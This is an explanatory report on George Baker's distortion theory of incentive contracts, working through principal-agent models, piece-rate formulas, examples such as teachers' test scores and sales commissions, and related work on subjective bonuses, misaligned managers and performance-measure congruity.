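# George Baker's distortion theory: what happens when an incentive contract rewards the wrong measure

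## Paying for performance when effort cannot be seen

George Baker's distortion theory concerns incentive contracts that pay people on a measure that differs from what the payer wants, such as paying a salesperson by the number of orders when the firm wants lasting profit. Baker, an economist at Harvard Business School, developed the theory in two papers. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) showed that such contracts generally fail to achieve the best attainable outcome, even when the person being paid is indifferent to risk. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) extended the argument to jobs with several tasks. In both papers, the mismatch leads people to put effort into the wrong things, so the best contract pays less for each unit measured.

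In the theory, a principal wants something done, and an agent does it and chooses how. Manager and employee are the obvious pair, and *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's (2016) Nobel lecture on these models, adds client and lawyer, patient and doctor, and a company's board and its chief executive. The principal cares about the true value, V, but cannot see the agent's effort, so pay has to depend on something observable, the performance measure P. The contracts in this report have the form w = s + bP, where w is total pay, s is a fixed salary and b is the piece rate, the pay per unit of the measure.

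Surplus is the true value produced, minus the agent's cost of effort and any cost of bearing risk. The first-best is the outcome with the largest surplus, which the parties would reach if they had full information and could direct the agent's effort. Economists look for the piece rate that maximises surplus because the salary can then divide that surplus in any proportion without changing what the agent does. Under any other piece rate, both sides can do better by switching to this one and adjusting the salary.

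Goodhart's law is a popular form of the worry about measures. The economist Charles Goodhart held that a pattern found in statistics tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018). The best-known version is Marilyn Strathern's, from 1997: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in FORRT's glossary of open scholarship).

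### The one-task model

Unlike Goodhart's law, the standard economic model can be used to work out how strongly a principal should tie pay to results in a simple case. The agent chooses effort a at a personal cost of a²/2, so each extra unit is harder than the last. The result is a + ε, where ε is noise (luck or measurement error) with mean zero and variance σ². The principal sees only this total and pays s + b(a + ε), where s is a fixed salary and b is the bonus per unit of the result.

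The agent is risk-averse, meaning that the agent dislikes variation in pay for its own sake, and r measures how strongly. If the noise is normally distributed and the agent's utility is exponential, as is usual, pay with variance b²σ² is worth ½rb²σ² less to the agent than the same average pay for certain. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, gives a short derivation of the best contract from these elements.

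One more unit of effort earns the agent b and costs a, so the agent works until a = b. The principal can predict this, and surplus then depends on the piece rate alone:

surplus = b − b²/2 − ½rσ²b²

Raising b slightly adds 1 − b through extra effort and takes away rσ²b through extra risk. The two balance at

b = 1/(1 + rσ²)

With rσ² = 0.25 the best rate is 0.8. The agent supplies 0.8 units of effort, against a first-best of 1, and surplus is 0.40. A rate of 1 would call forth the full unit of effort, but the agent would then bear risk worth 0.125 and surplus would drop to 0.375. (For other cost functions, rσ² is multiplied by the rate at which marginal cost rises, so the best contract also pays less to an agent who responds less.)

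For a risk-neutral agent, who cares only about average pay, r is zero and the best rate is 1. In the lecture notes *Monitoring, Measurement and Risk*, Autor (2003) describes this as renting the job to the worker. The salary is negative, so the agent pays a fixed fee. The agent then keeps everything the work produces and therefore has an incentive to choose the first-best effort. Here the fee could be as high as 0.5, the whole surplus.

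James Mirrlees showed in the 1970s that the straight-line contract is not the best one in this model. A contract that pays a fixed wage above a low cutoff and punishes the agent very harshly below it can come as close to first-best as one likes. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom defended the straight-line contract in 1987 with a model in which the agent works over a period and watches the results come in, which makes a cutoff work badly. Holmström's example is a salesperson with a monthly target. Someone far short of the target near the end of the month, or already past it, gains by pushing sales into the next month. Under a straight-line contract, each additional sale always pays the same, so the salesperson gains nothing by delaying it.

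As Autor points out, the only difficulty in this model is that a firm cannot give a risk-averse worker both full incentives and full insurance. Incentives may therefore be too weak to produce first-best effort, but an incentive rate of 1 or less never produces too much effort or effort of the wrong kind. Measuring output more accurately would solve most of the problem.

The model is hard to reconcile with how firms pay. It implies lower piece rates where output is more uncertain, but Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, observed that empirical research had not clearly found this pattern. Many employees also have no piece rate at all, including some whose output is easy to count.

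The model also assumes that a contract can refer to everything the principal cares about. It calls a + ε "output" and treats it as easy to measure, but the principal's payoff is a + ε minus wages, so a + ε has to include quality, reputation, the state of the machines, next year's customers and anything else the principal values. Gibbons calls this a strong but unremarked assumption. In the notation used here, the model sets P equal to V. The solution for the risk-neutral agent depends entirely on this assumption, because selling an agent the full value of a job requires a contract that can refer to that value.

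### Rewarding A while hoping for B

Outside economics, the management scholar Steven Kerr had already described the problem in a well-known 1975 essay on organisations that reward one kind of behaviour while hoping for another. The revised version, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1995), is mostly a collection of cases, such as universities that hope for good teaching but reward publications, and companies that hope for teamwork but reward individual effort.

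The most detailed example is the health claims division of an American insurance company. The firm wanted accurate payments and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Underpaid policyholders complained but overpaid ones tended to keep quiet, so new staff soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" The division also gave its outstanding workers a 5 per cent rise and almost everyone else 4 per cent, but anyone absent or late three times in six months lost the entire rise. Employees came to work on time but were rather indifferent to the quality of their work.

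Some of the cases are weaker evidence. In Broward County, Florida, court-appointed psychiatrists earned $325 for judging an elderly or disabled person incapacitated and $125 for judging the person competent. Of the 598 proceedings completed in 1993, 570 ended in a finding of incapacity. The higher fee may have encouraged that finding. But people presumably bring such proceedings mainly when they have grounds for concern, and Kerr offers no comparison with a county that paid a flat fee.

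Kerr attributed the folly to four causes. Two reappear in the economics literature: managers' fascination with "objective" criteria, and too much weight on the parts of a job that are easy to see. The other two are hypocrisy, where the rewarder secretly wants what the rewards produce, and a preference for fairness over efficiency.

Gibbons admits, "to my continuing embarrassment", that the one-task model cannot even express the title of Kerr's "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B", because A and B are the same thing in the model. Kerr advised managers to find out what they were currently rewarding, which is sensible but leaves open how strongly to tie pay to a flawed measure when no better one exists. Autor describes Baker's 1992 paper as the formal version of Kerr's insight. A different formal treatment had appeared in 1991.

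### Teachers and test scores

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, began from a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing from their lessons in favour of the basic skills on the test, and thought a fixed wage would be better. A model with one task can represent only the supporters' argument, so Holmström and Milgrom gave the agent several tasks.

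Cheating is the more dramatic risk. Holmström recounts a scandal in Atlanta, where an investigation found cheating on the 2009 tests at 44 of 56 schools and held 178 teachers and principals responsible for changing pupils' answers to correct ones. However, the model does not assume dishonesty and applies even to a conscientious teacher with limited energy.

Let a₁ be effort on basic skills and a₂ effort on higher-order thinking. The test measures only the first, with noise, so P = a₁ + ε. The principal values both, and the teacher's cost depends on both. If the teacher does a positive amount of each, the best piece rate on the test score is

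b = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

where

- B₁ and B₂ are the marginal products of the two tasks, the true value that one more unit of effort adds on basic skills and on higher-order thinking;
- C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which the marginal cost of each task rises as the teacher does more of that same task;
- C₁₂ is the amount by which one more unit of effort on either task raises the marginal cost of the other;
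- r and σ² are the teacher's risk aversion and the variance of the noise in the test score, as before.

The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount by which a₂ falls when a higher piece rate raises a₁ by one unit. The teacher is not paid for a₂, so does it only until a little more would start to be a burden, and that point comes sooner when a₁ is higher. The numerator is the value of a unit of basic-skills teaching, less the value of the other teaching it displaces. The denominator is the usual allowance for risk, with the cost term adjusted because the teacher can ease off on the unmeasured task. If the tasks do not interact, C₁₂ is zero and the formula reduces to the one-task version.

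If B₁, B₂, C₁₁ and C₂₂ are all 1, C₁₂ is 0.5 and the agent is not risk-averse, the best rate is 0.5, compared with 1 in the one-task model. Adding the earlier allowance for risk, rσ² = 0.25, lowers it only slightly further, to 0.42. As C₁₂ rises towards 1, the tasks become perfect substitutes that draw on the same attention, and the best rate falls towards zero. It is 0.1 when C₁₂ is 0.9. If practice in one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the principal should pay more than the one-task rate.

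One cost function with these properties is a₁²/2 + a₂²/2 + a₁a₂/2 − a₁ − a₂. The last two terms mean that the teacher enjoys the first part of either kind of teaching. For a risk-neutral teacher, three piece rates then have these effects:

| Piece rate on test score | Effort on basic skills | Effort on higher-order thinking | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.17 |
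| 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

Paying the full value of a basic-skills unit produces no more surplus here than paying nothing for it. The moderate rate produces more than either, but well below the first-best surplus of 2.67, which would require 1.33 units of each kind of teaching.

All this depends on the teacher doing some of the unmeasured task unpaid. Holmström and Milgrom explicitly assume that teachers will teach some higher-order thinking without any financial reason to. Such goodwill makes no difference to the best contract in a one-task model, but in the teacher's case a strong incentive destroys it. If the cost function above did not include enjoyment, a₂ would be zero at every positive piece rate. The incentive would then have nothing to displace, and the best rate for a risk-neutral teacher would go back to 1. So the argument against test-based pay is strongest for schools whose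 teachers already do valuable things that nobody measures, and weak for other schools.

The same reasoning can justify having no incentive pay at all. Holmström and Milgrom consider a builder remodelling a house, where finishing on time is easy to verify but courtesy and attention to detail are not. If the job is worthless to the owner without some of that unmeasured care, and the builder can divide time freely between the two, any bonus for punctuality leads the builder to neglect that care entirely. A fixed wage is then best, even if the builder is risk-neutral. They suggest this is why home remodelling contracts rarely reward timely completion while commercial contracts, whose buyers can specify and check quality, often do. This explanation is plausible, though they concede that homeowners' frequent design changes, which would void the clause, could also explain it.

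A principal in this position can also separate the tasks. If one teacher covers the tested skills and another covers the rest, the first can have a strong incentive and the second a fixed wage, and neither has to choose between the two kinds of skills.

Risk aversion played no part in the fall from 1 to 0.5 or in the builder's fixed wage. A risk-neutral agent could ordinarily buy the job, but not if nobody can observe its full value well enough to transfer it, a point Holmström and Milgrom credit to Baker. In their teacher example, however, there is a sound measure of something worth having, and the damage occurs because tasks compete for the teacher's effort. Baker's models do not need that competition, because paying on the measure itself rewards effort in the wrong proportions or at the wrong times.

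## The 1992 model: a better-informed agent paid on the wrong measure

In Baker's 1992 model, the agent has one task and is indifferent to risk. Neither competing tasks nor the cost of bearing risk can therefore explain a weak incentive. The damage comes from the agent knowing more than the principal. Events happen in this order:

1. The principal and the agent sign a contract that pays s + bP.
2. The agent alone learns the state of the world, such as which customers are close to buying or which research idea is ripe.
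3. The agent chooses how much effort, e, to make.
4. Both sides see P, and the principal pays.

The principal never learns the state and cannot write V into the contract. The agent signs before learning the state, so the salary only has to make the job worth taking on average.

The state matters because it changes what effort achieves. Let Vₑ be the true value that one more unit of effort adds, and Pₑ the amount it adds to the measure. On some days an hour's work adds a lot to both, and on others to only one. The units of P are arbitrary (a firm can pay per order or per hundred orders), so Baker scales the measure to make Pₑ and Vₑ equal on average. A piece rate of 1 then pays the agent, on average, what a unit of effort is worth. Any remaining problem must come from differences between Pₑ and Vₑ in particular states.

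### The best piece rate

Suppose that in any given state V and P rise in proportion to effort, and that effort costs the agent e²/2. One more unit earns the agent bPₑ and costs e, so the agent chooses e = bPₑ. The first-best effort is e = Vₑ. Writing E[ ] for an average over all the states, the surplus the parties can expect is

surplus = E[Vₑe − e²/2] = b·E[VₑPₑ] − b²·E[Pₑ²]/2

Raising b slightly adds E[VₑPₑ] in value and takes away b·E[Pₑ²] in extra effort cost. The two balance at

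b* = E[VₑPₑ] / E[Pₑ²]

If the common average of Vₑ and Pₑ is 1, their standard deviations across states are σᵥ and σₚ, and their correlation is ρ, this becomes

b* = (ρσᵥσₚ + 1) / (σₚ² + 1)

Surplus falls short of first-best by half the average squared gap between Vₑ and bPₑ. The best piece rate, b*, minimizes this shortfall, so it is the slope of the least-squares line through the origin that predicts Vₑ from Pₑ.

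The contract achieves first-best only if that gap is zero in every state, which under Baker's scaling means that Pₑ must equal Vₑ. P and V themselves can still differ greatly. For example, a shop's profit depends on its rent and a manager's sales figures do not, but this is harmless because the manager's effort does not change the rent. Pure noise in P is also harmless, since this agent is risk-neutral. A measure can also move closely with true value and still be a bad basis for pay. An ice-cream seller's customer count and the firm's profit both rise in hot weather, but the seller can also raise the count by giving away free samples.

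The formula gives a rate below 1 only when ρσᵥ is smaller than σₚ. This holds whenever the measure's marginal product varies at least as much as the true one and the two are not perfectly correlated. If Vₑ varies much more than Pₑ but in the same direction, the best rate is above 1, because the measure understates how much more valuable effort is in the good states. For example, if two states are equally likely, with Pₑ equal to 5 in the first and 10 in the second, and Vₑ equal to 2.5 in the first and 12.5 in the second, b* is 1.1.

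### Two states that point in opposite directions

In an illustrative case, two states are equally likely. In state 1, a unit of effort adds 5 to the measure and 10 to true value. In state 2, it adds 10 to the measure and 5 to true value. Both marginal products average 7.5, and their correlation is −1. The best piece rate is still positive, even though a piece rate on this measure pays most for effort when effort is worth least. E[VₑPₑ] is 50 and E[Pₑ²] is 62.5, so b* = 50/62.5 = 0.8.

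The rate is positive because effort is worth something in both states, and without a piece rate the agent would make none. If effort again costs the agent e²/2, different piece rates have these effects:

| | Effort in state 1 | Effort in state 2 | Average surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| Piece rate 1 | 5 | 10 | 18.75 |
| Piece rate 1.6 | 8 | 16 | 0 |
| First-best | 10 | 5 | 31.25 |

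At the best rate, the agent works twice as hard in state 2 as in state 1, but should do the opposite. A higher rate brings effort in state 1 closer to 10 but increases the excess effort in state 2. At a rate of 1.6, that excess eliminates the entire surplus.

The principal would do better with an agent who did not know the state. At a piece rate of 1, such an agent would expect each unit of effort to earn 7.5 and would supply 7.5 units in both states, for an average surplus of 28.125. Knowing the state could raise surplus to 31.25 if the agent used that knowledge well, but under a contract that pays only on P, it lowers surplus to 20.

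The principal can do better if effort is observable, even without knowing the state. The contract can then have two piece rates, d for each unit of effort and b for each unit of the measure, and the agent chooses e = d + bPₑ. This removes the requirement that the line pass through the origin. With both averages set to 1, ordinary regression gives

b = ρσᵥ/σₚ and d = 1 − ρσᵥ/σₚ

The payment for effort now determines how hard the agent works on average, so the payment on P only has to make the agent respond to the state. If Pₑ and Vₑ are uncorrelated, P is useless for that purpose and the principal should pay for effort alone. If they are negatively correlated, the principal should charge the agent for each unit of P.

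In the two-state example, b is −1 and d is 15 in the original units. The agent chooses 10 units of effort in state 1 and 5 in state 2, which is first-best, even though the measure is the same one that misdirected effort before. A perfect result is guaranteed with two states, because two points always lie on a line, but not with three or more. The 0.8 in the one-rate contract was a compromise because a single rate had to both motivate the agent to work and guide the agent's response to the state.

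### Patents, commissions and comparisons with colleagues

Baker applies the model to gaming, which means raising the measure through actions that add little or no true value. Suppose a firm wants valuable inventions but pays a scientist for each patent. The scientist knows which projects will produce patents easily and which will produce something useful. A higher payment per patent makes the scientist work harder, especially on projects that are easy to patent. Every patent may still be genuine. The firm cannot fix this by telling the scientist which projects to choose, because it hired the scientist for that knowledge.

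Sales commissions based on revenue have the same weakness when the firm cares about profit. Suppose an hour of selling brings in $50 of revenue on hard days and $100 on easy ones at both firm A and firm B. Firm A earns a 20 per cent margin on everything, so a 20 per cent commission matches the salesperson's reward to the firm's gain every day and achieves the first-best result. Firm B earns 40 per cent on the product sold on hard days and 10 per cent on the one sold on easy days. An hour of selling earns each firm an average of $15 in profit, but the best commission in firm B is only 16 per cent, and it produces 64 per cent of the first-best surplus.

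Varying margins alone do not lower the best commission. If firm B's margins still averaged 20 per cent but were unrelated to how easy each product was to sell, the best commission would also be 20 per cent. Surplus would still fall short, because the salesperson would ignore the difference between profitable and unprofitable sales. A firm therefore cannot judge its measure by whether its best commission looks normal.

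The third application is relative performance evaluation, which means judging people against their colleagues or competitors. In the standard model, subtracting the colleagues' average removes shared luck from pay, which protects a risk-averse agent. The agent in Baker's model is risk-neutral and doesn't need this protection. Subtracting a number the agent cannot influence leaves Pₑ unchanged in every state, so it changes neither the best piece rate nor the surplus.

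A comparison that changes Pₑ does matter. Suppose the firm pays a salesperson on the ratio of their orders to their colleagues' average, and a boom doubles the orders that everyone gets from an hour's work. The ratio removes the effect of the boom, which is an improvement if the extra orders are worthless, for example because customers later cancel them. If the extra orders are as valuable as any others, the salesperson should work harder during the boom, but the ratio removes the incentive to do so.

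### Adding a supervisor's judgement

A firm can also drop a bad measure. Sears paid its car-repair mechanics on the profits from repairs that customers authorised, and abolished the scheme in 1992 after mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary work. A supervisor can often recognise good work without being able to prove it in court, and many firms use such judgements alongside a formula. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1994) added a bonus based on the supervisor's judgement to the 1992 model.

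In their version, Vₑ is always 1 and Pₑ, which they call μ, varies from day to day around an average of 1. Because Vₑ doesn't vary, the best piece rate simplifies to 1/(1 + var μ), where var μ is the variance of μ. The firm also promises to pay a bonus if it judges that the worker has produced something of value. This judgement is accurate, so a bonus of 1 would achieve the first-best outcome without any piece rate.

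No court can enforce the promise, so the firm will keep its word only if breaking it would cost more in future profit than withholding the bonus saves today. After a broken promise, the worker never trusts a bonus again but will still accept a piece rate. A better objective measure raises the profit the firm can earn after breaking its promise, which increases the temptation to cheat. Workers foresee this, so if the measure is good enough, the firm cannot credibly promise any bonus, even one that would otherwise have achieved first-best.

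Baker and colleagues say bonuses become impossible when the measure is "sufficiently close to perfect", but in their numerical example it does not have to be very close. At a discount rate of 8 per cent, bonuses are impossible whenever var μ is below 12/13. At that threshold, the best piece rate is 0.52 and achieves only 52 per cent of the first-best surplus, before subtracting what the worker could earn elsewhere. With a worse measure (var μ = 2), their formulas give a bonus of 0.56 and a piece rate of 0.15, compared with a piece rate of 0.33 without the bonus.

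The effect reverses when a piece rate alone would lose money, because the firm then has no profitable contract to switch to if it breaks its promise to pay a bonus. A better measure makes the relationship more profitable without making it more attractive to break the promise, so the firm can promise a larger bonus. In the same example, at a discount rate of 9 per cent, neither a bonus nor a piece rate is viable alone when var μ is between about 3.2 and 10.3, but the two together are.

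A supervisor may also be able to tell, after the event, how easy the measure was to move. The ideal piece rate would then be 1/μ, which is high on days when effort barely moved the measure and low on days when effort moved it too easily. The agent again has to trust the firm, which is most tempted to cheat when the rate is high, because it then owes the largest payments.

In their 1993 working paper, Baker and colleagues offer some company cases as evidence. At Lincoln Electric, which makes arc-welding equipment, workers earned about half their pay from piece rates and the rest from a year-end bonus based on supervisors' ratings. Baker and colleagues suggest that productive piece-rate work made the relationship too valuable for the firm to risk by withholding bonuses. This is plausible, but in the theory, a better measure can either increase or reduce the use of bonuses. A firm that relies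 heavily on both piece rates and bonuses is therefore weak support unless one also knows how distorted its piece rate is and whether it could survive on piece rates alone.

### Hiring a manager with different priorities

Another way to deal with a bad measure is to choose a different agent. *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) extends Baker's model to a manager who divides a resource, such as a budget, between two activities. A later paper, *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026), has the same core model and formula for the ideal manager. It appeared in June 2026, and an August revision added an analysis of how managers might signal their preferences.

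Their main example is a company that cares about profit and its social impact. Each has its own measure and piece rate, and the profit measure is better. As in Baker's model, the manager privately knows how spending will affect both the measures and the true results. Incentives make the manager use that knowledge, so the company should set a higher piece rate for profit, where the measure is a better guide. But this also shifts the average budget further towards profit than the company wants. Raising the piece rate for social impact to correct this would encourage gaming. The company also can't use Holmström and Milgrom's remedy of giving the two tasks to different people, because dividing the budget is a single decision.

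The company can instead hire someone who cares more about impact than it does. Such a manager starts from a budget that favours impact, and the strong profit incentive pulls it back. If the marginal products all vary equally, the ideal manager's preferred share for impact exceeds the company's by

(ρ₂ − ρ₁) / (3c + k)

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the correlations between measured and true marginal products for impact and for profit. The costs to the manager and to the company of departing from their own preferred budgets rise with c and k respectively.

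Suppose that in these formulas c and k are 1, ρ₁ is 0.3 and ρ₂ is 0.9. If the manager shares the company's priorities, the best piece rates are 0.25 on impact and 0.35 on profit, and the manager gives impact, on average, 10 percentage points less of the budget than the company would like. The ideal manager would prefer to give impact 15 points more than the company would. The best rates for that manager are 0.225 and 0.375, and the average budget split is then exactly what the company prefers.

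Choosing the biased manager brings only a modest benefit. Compared with an aligned manager on a fixed salary, the best incentive contract yields 0.195 more surplus with an aligned manager and 0.2025 more with the biased one, so choosing the biased manager increases the gain by about 4 per cent. Even if the profit measure were perfect and the impact measure worthless, the increase would be only 12.5 per cent at these values of c and k. A company could easily lose that much by misjudging a candidate's preferences, which the basic model assumes it can observe.

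The result is also narrower than the title *Misaligned Agents* suggests. A manager's bias helps only if it is towards the badly measured activity, and too much of it does harm. An aligned manager is still the best choice if the two activities are equally well measured, even if both measures are poor. Chaigneau and Sahuguet show that the same is true if the manager has no useful private information.

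Chaigneau and colleagues use the model to explain why many companies announce a social purpose but tie executives' pay mostly to the share price. Critics call this greenwashing, but in the model a sincere company with an impact-minded manager would do the same. Because both explanations fit the same pay contract, testing them would require evidence of what managers care about. They suggest looking at managers' donations, affiliations and voting records.

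## The 2002 model: several tasks, and a measure judged by distortion and risk

Baker's 2002 model gives the agent several tasks, as Holmström and Milgrom's does. The 1992 model implicitly had several tasks too, because the agent chooses a separate amount of effort for each state of the world, for example by working harder on days when customers are ready to buy. Holmström and Milgrom pointed out that such a plan is mathematically the same as a list of efforts on different tasks. A principal who cannot tell which state the agent acted in is therefore in the same position as one who cannot tell which task the agent worked on.

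The two theories differ in what they assume about the cost of effort. In Holmström and Milgrom's teacher example, tasks compete for effort. Baker's result does not require this competition, only convex effort costs (each further unit of effort on a task costs more than the last) and a measure that responds to the tasks in different proportions than true value does.

Holmström and Milgrom write that risk aversion "is not essential" to their analysis, and the builder's fixed wage did not depend on it. Some economists have mistakenly located the difference in risk because they think Holmström and Milgrom's weak incentives require a risk-averse agent.

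### The angle between f and g

Suppose the agent chooses a list of efforts a = (a₁, a₂, …), one for each task. The list f contains the marginal product of each task on true value, and g contains the marginal products on the measure. Then

V = f·a and P = g·a + ε

where f·a stands for f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + … and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ². Effort costs the agent a·a/2, half the sum of the squared efforts, so all the tasks are equally hard and none affects the cost of another.

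One more unit of effort on the first task earns the agent bg₁ and costs a₁, and the same holds for every other task. The agent therefore chooses a = bg, whereas the first-best efforts are a = f. The piece rate determines how much the agent works, but it has no influence on how the agent divides the work, which always follows the proportions in g. Writing |g| for the length of g (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), surplus is

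surplus = b(f·g) − b²|g|²/2 − ½rσ²b²

and the best piece rate is

b* = f·g / (|g|² + rσ²) = |f||g| cos θ / (|g|² + rσ²)

Here θ is the angle between f and g. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, follow Baker in using this angle to measure distortion. At 0 degrees, the performance measure rewards the tasks in exactly the right proportions, while at 90 degrees, paying on it produces nothing of value.

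In the two-state example from the 1992 model, f is (10, 5) and g is (5, 10), so the cosine is 100/125, or 0.8. The best piece rate was also 0.8 because the two lists have the same length and the agent is risk-neutral. (If the states are not equally likely, each entry has to be multiplied by the square root of its state's probability before calculating the angle.)

For a risk-neutral agent, the formula simplifies to b* = (|f|/|g|) cos θ. Gibbons calls |f|/|g| scaling and cos θ alignment. Scaling partly reflects the measure's arbitrary units. With a risk-averse agent, the length of g also has a real effect, because effort moves the measure further relative to the noise when g is longer. Kaarbøe and Olsen note that the best rate therefore rises with |g| until |g|² equals rσ², and then falls.

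Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, used this model to split the surplus under the best contract into three parts:

surplus = first-best surplus × cos²θ × 1/(1 + rσ²/|g|²)

The first-best surplus is |f|²/2. The squared cosine is the share of it that the contract would achieve with a risk-neutral agent. The last term is the proportion of that share left after allowing for risk, and it depends on the measure's signal-to-noise ratio, |g|²/σ². In the two-state example, the squared cosine is 0.64, which matches the surplus of 20 out of a possible 31.25. An angle of 10 degrees loses only 3 per cent of the first-best surplus, but 30 degrees loses 25 per cent and 45 degrees loses half.

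### A teacher who can drill for the test

In the earlier example, the teacher's test records only basic skills. If the two kinds of teaching are equally valuable and no longer compete for effort, then f is (1, 1), g is (1, 0) and the angle between them is 45 degrees. For a risk-neutral teacher, the best piece rate is 1, which yields half the first-best surplus.

Suppose there is a third task, drilling pupils in the test's question formats, which raises scores as much as real teaching but has no value. Then f is (1, 1, 0) and g is (1, 0, 1). The angle between them widens to 60 degrees, and the best piece rate falls to 1/2.

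| | Piece rate | Effort on basic skills | Effort on higher-order thinking | Effort on drilling | Share of first-best surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drilling possible | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | 1/2 |
| Drilling possible, same rate | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Drilling possible, best rate | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Drilling possible, best rate when rσ² = 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

Distortion does not always lower the best piece rate. Leaving higher-order thinking out of the test halves the surplus, but the best rate is still 1 because there is no higher-order teaching for the incentive to displace. Drilling lowers the best rate because a higher rate also encourages wasted effort. In Baker's model, then, a strong incentive can still be best when the measure merely misses something valuable, but the incentive should be weaker if the agent can raise the measure through wasted effort.

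Drilling affects the contract in the same way as noise. It adds 1 to |g|² in the formula for b*, just as rσ² = 1 would. The best piece rate and the resulting surplus are therefore the same for a risk-neutral teacher who can drill as for a risk-averse teacher with rσ² = 1 who cannot. Holmström and Milgrom similarly say in a footnote that an agent's ability to manipulate the measure leads to the same best incentives as random error. A weak incentive alone therefore doesn't show whether a firm is worried about risk or about gaming.

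### Correlation and alignment

The ice-cream seller's customer count moved closely with profit but was a bad basis for pay. As Gibbons recounts, Baker (2000), in *The Use of Performance Measures in Incentive Contracting*, used the model with several tasks to explain how this can happen. The correlation between P and V depends on the random events that affect them if the agent's effort stays roughly the same from month to month, whereas the angle depends only on how effort affects each.

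Gibbons's example is a division's accounting earnings and the company's share price. The business cycle affects both, so they may be highly correlated. But only the share price reflects actions that pay off in the long run, so a manager paid on earnings has no reason to take those actions.

Suppose that short-run and long-run actions are equally valuable and earnings reflect only the short-run ones. The angle is again 45 degrees. If V and P each have independent noise with a variance of 1, their correlation is zero when effort is constant. Adding a shared shock with a variance of 9 raises the correlation to 0.9 but leaves the angle at 45 degrees. If the manager is slightly risk-averse (r = 0.1), the shock lowers the surplus under the best contract from 45 per cent to 25 per cent of the first-best level, because the manager's pay now varies with the business cycle.

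The reverse can also happen. If f and g are identical but V and P have independent noise, past data may show no correlation between V and P, yet a risk-neutral agent paid on P would choose the first-best efforts. To learn the angle between f and g, a firm needs to know how V and P would change if the agent worked differently, and it cannot learn that from records of a period when effort was steady.

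### Precise measures, inputs and degrading tests

Kaarbøe and Olsen list three puzzles that Baker sought to explain in his 2002 paper, including why firms give little weight to some very precise measures. In a model with one task, the signal-to-noise ratio is enough to rank measures. Schnedler (2006) credits this result to Kim and Suh (1991) in *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics, and the Trade-Off between Insurance*. With several tasks, the angle between a measure and true value matters too. Paying on an error-free attendance record would achieve only 3 per cent of the first-best surplus if that angle were 80 degrees. A measure at 20 degrees would achieve 44 per cent even if risk halved the surplus it could otherwise produce.

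Another puzzle is whether to pay for inputs, such as sales calls, or outputs, such as profit. In the model, both are measures with an angle and a signal-to-noise ratio. Inputs are often easy to count accurately but cover only part of the job, while outputs cover more of it but also depend on luck. For example, if f is (1, 1), an error-free count of the first task achieves half the first-best surplus. Profit, with g equal to (1, 1), achieves 1/(1 + rσ²/2), which is better only if rσ² is below 2.

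The remaining puzzle is why measures that seem informative degrade when firms start basing pay on them. Many school systems test pupils without rewarding teachers for the scores. Those teachers have no reason to drill, so differences in scores largely reflect differences in teaching. In the example above, a piece rate of 1/2 raises the score by 1, but half of that increase comes from drilling. The angle is 60 degrees with or without the piece rate, but no one could detect this from the scores until teachers had a reason to drill.

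Kaarbøe and Olsen object that teachers may still have a reason to drill students for a test even if the school leaves it out of the pay contract. Good scores may persuade administrators that a teacher is talented, and so lead to a higher salary later or a better class.

Their own model adds such career incentives and reaches some different conclusions. If an agent's reputation depends on a signal that is well aligned with true value, career ambition already motivates useful effort, and the firm can offer a low piece rate. If the signal is distorted, the firm may need a higher piece rate to direct effort elsewhere. It may also do better to promote whoever has the best verifiable results, rather than the person it believes to be most able. This removes the incentive to improve the distorted signal, but the firm will sometimes promote the wrong person.

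### Congruity and combinations of measures

Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie analysed a more general version of the 2002 model in 1994, with any number of measures, and called the match between a measure and the principal's objective "congruity". Gibbons and Kaplan (2015), in *Formal Measures in Informal Management*, credit Feltham and Xie with developing the basic model, in the spirit of Holmström and Milgrom's paper and Baker's 1992 paper. In 2002, Baker added the cosine as an index of congruity.

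Budde (2007), in *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard*, extended the squared cosine to contracts with several measures. For a risk-neutral agent, the share of first-best surplus is the squared cosine of the angle between f and the best weighted combination of the measures. A second measure can therefore be useful even if it records something worthless. If the school in the drilling example can also count hours of drilling, it can pay 1 for each unit of the test score and deduct 1 for each unit of drilling, which leaves the teacher with no reason to drill. The share of first-best surplus rises from a quarter to a half. Adding an accurate measure of higher-order thinking would bring the surplus to the first-best level.

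Budde applied this result to the balanced scorecard, a set of financial and non-financial measures that Robert Kaplan and David Norton proposed for companies. Kaplan and Norton were wary of putting these measures into a pay formula, because managers might do well on a few at the expense of the rest. Budde calls a scorecard balanced if no change in effort can change one measure without also changing true value or another measure. A formula based on a balanced scorecard can achieve first-best with a risk-neutral manager, so the model does not support Kaplan and Norton's concern.

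However, this requires every measure on the scorecard to be usable in an enforceable contract. If no measure is redundant and even one is too subjective for a court, a pay formula alone cannot achieve first-best. Customer and employee surveys often have this problem.

### When some tasks are harder than others

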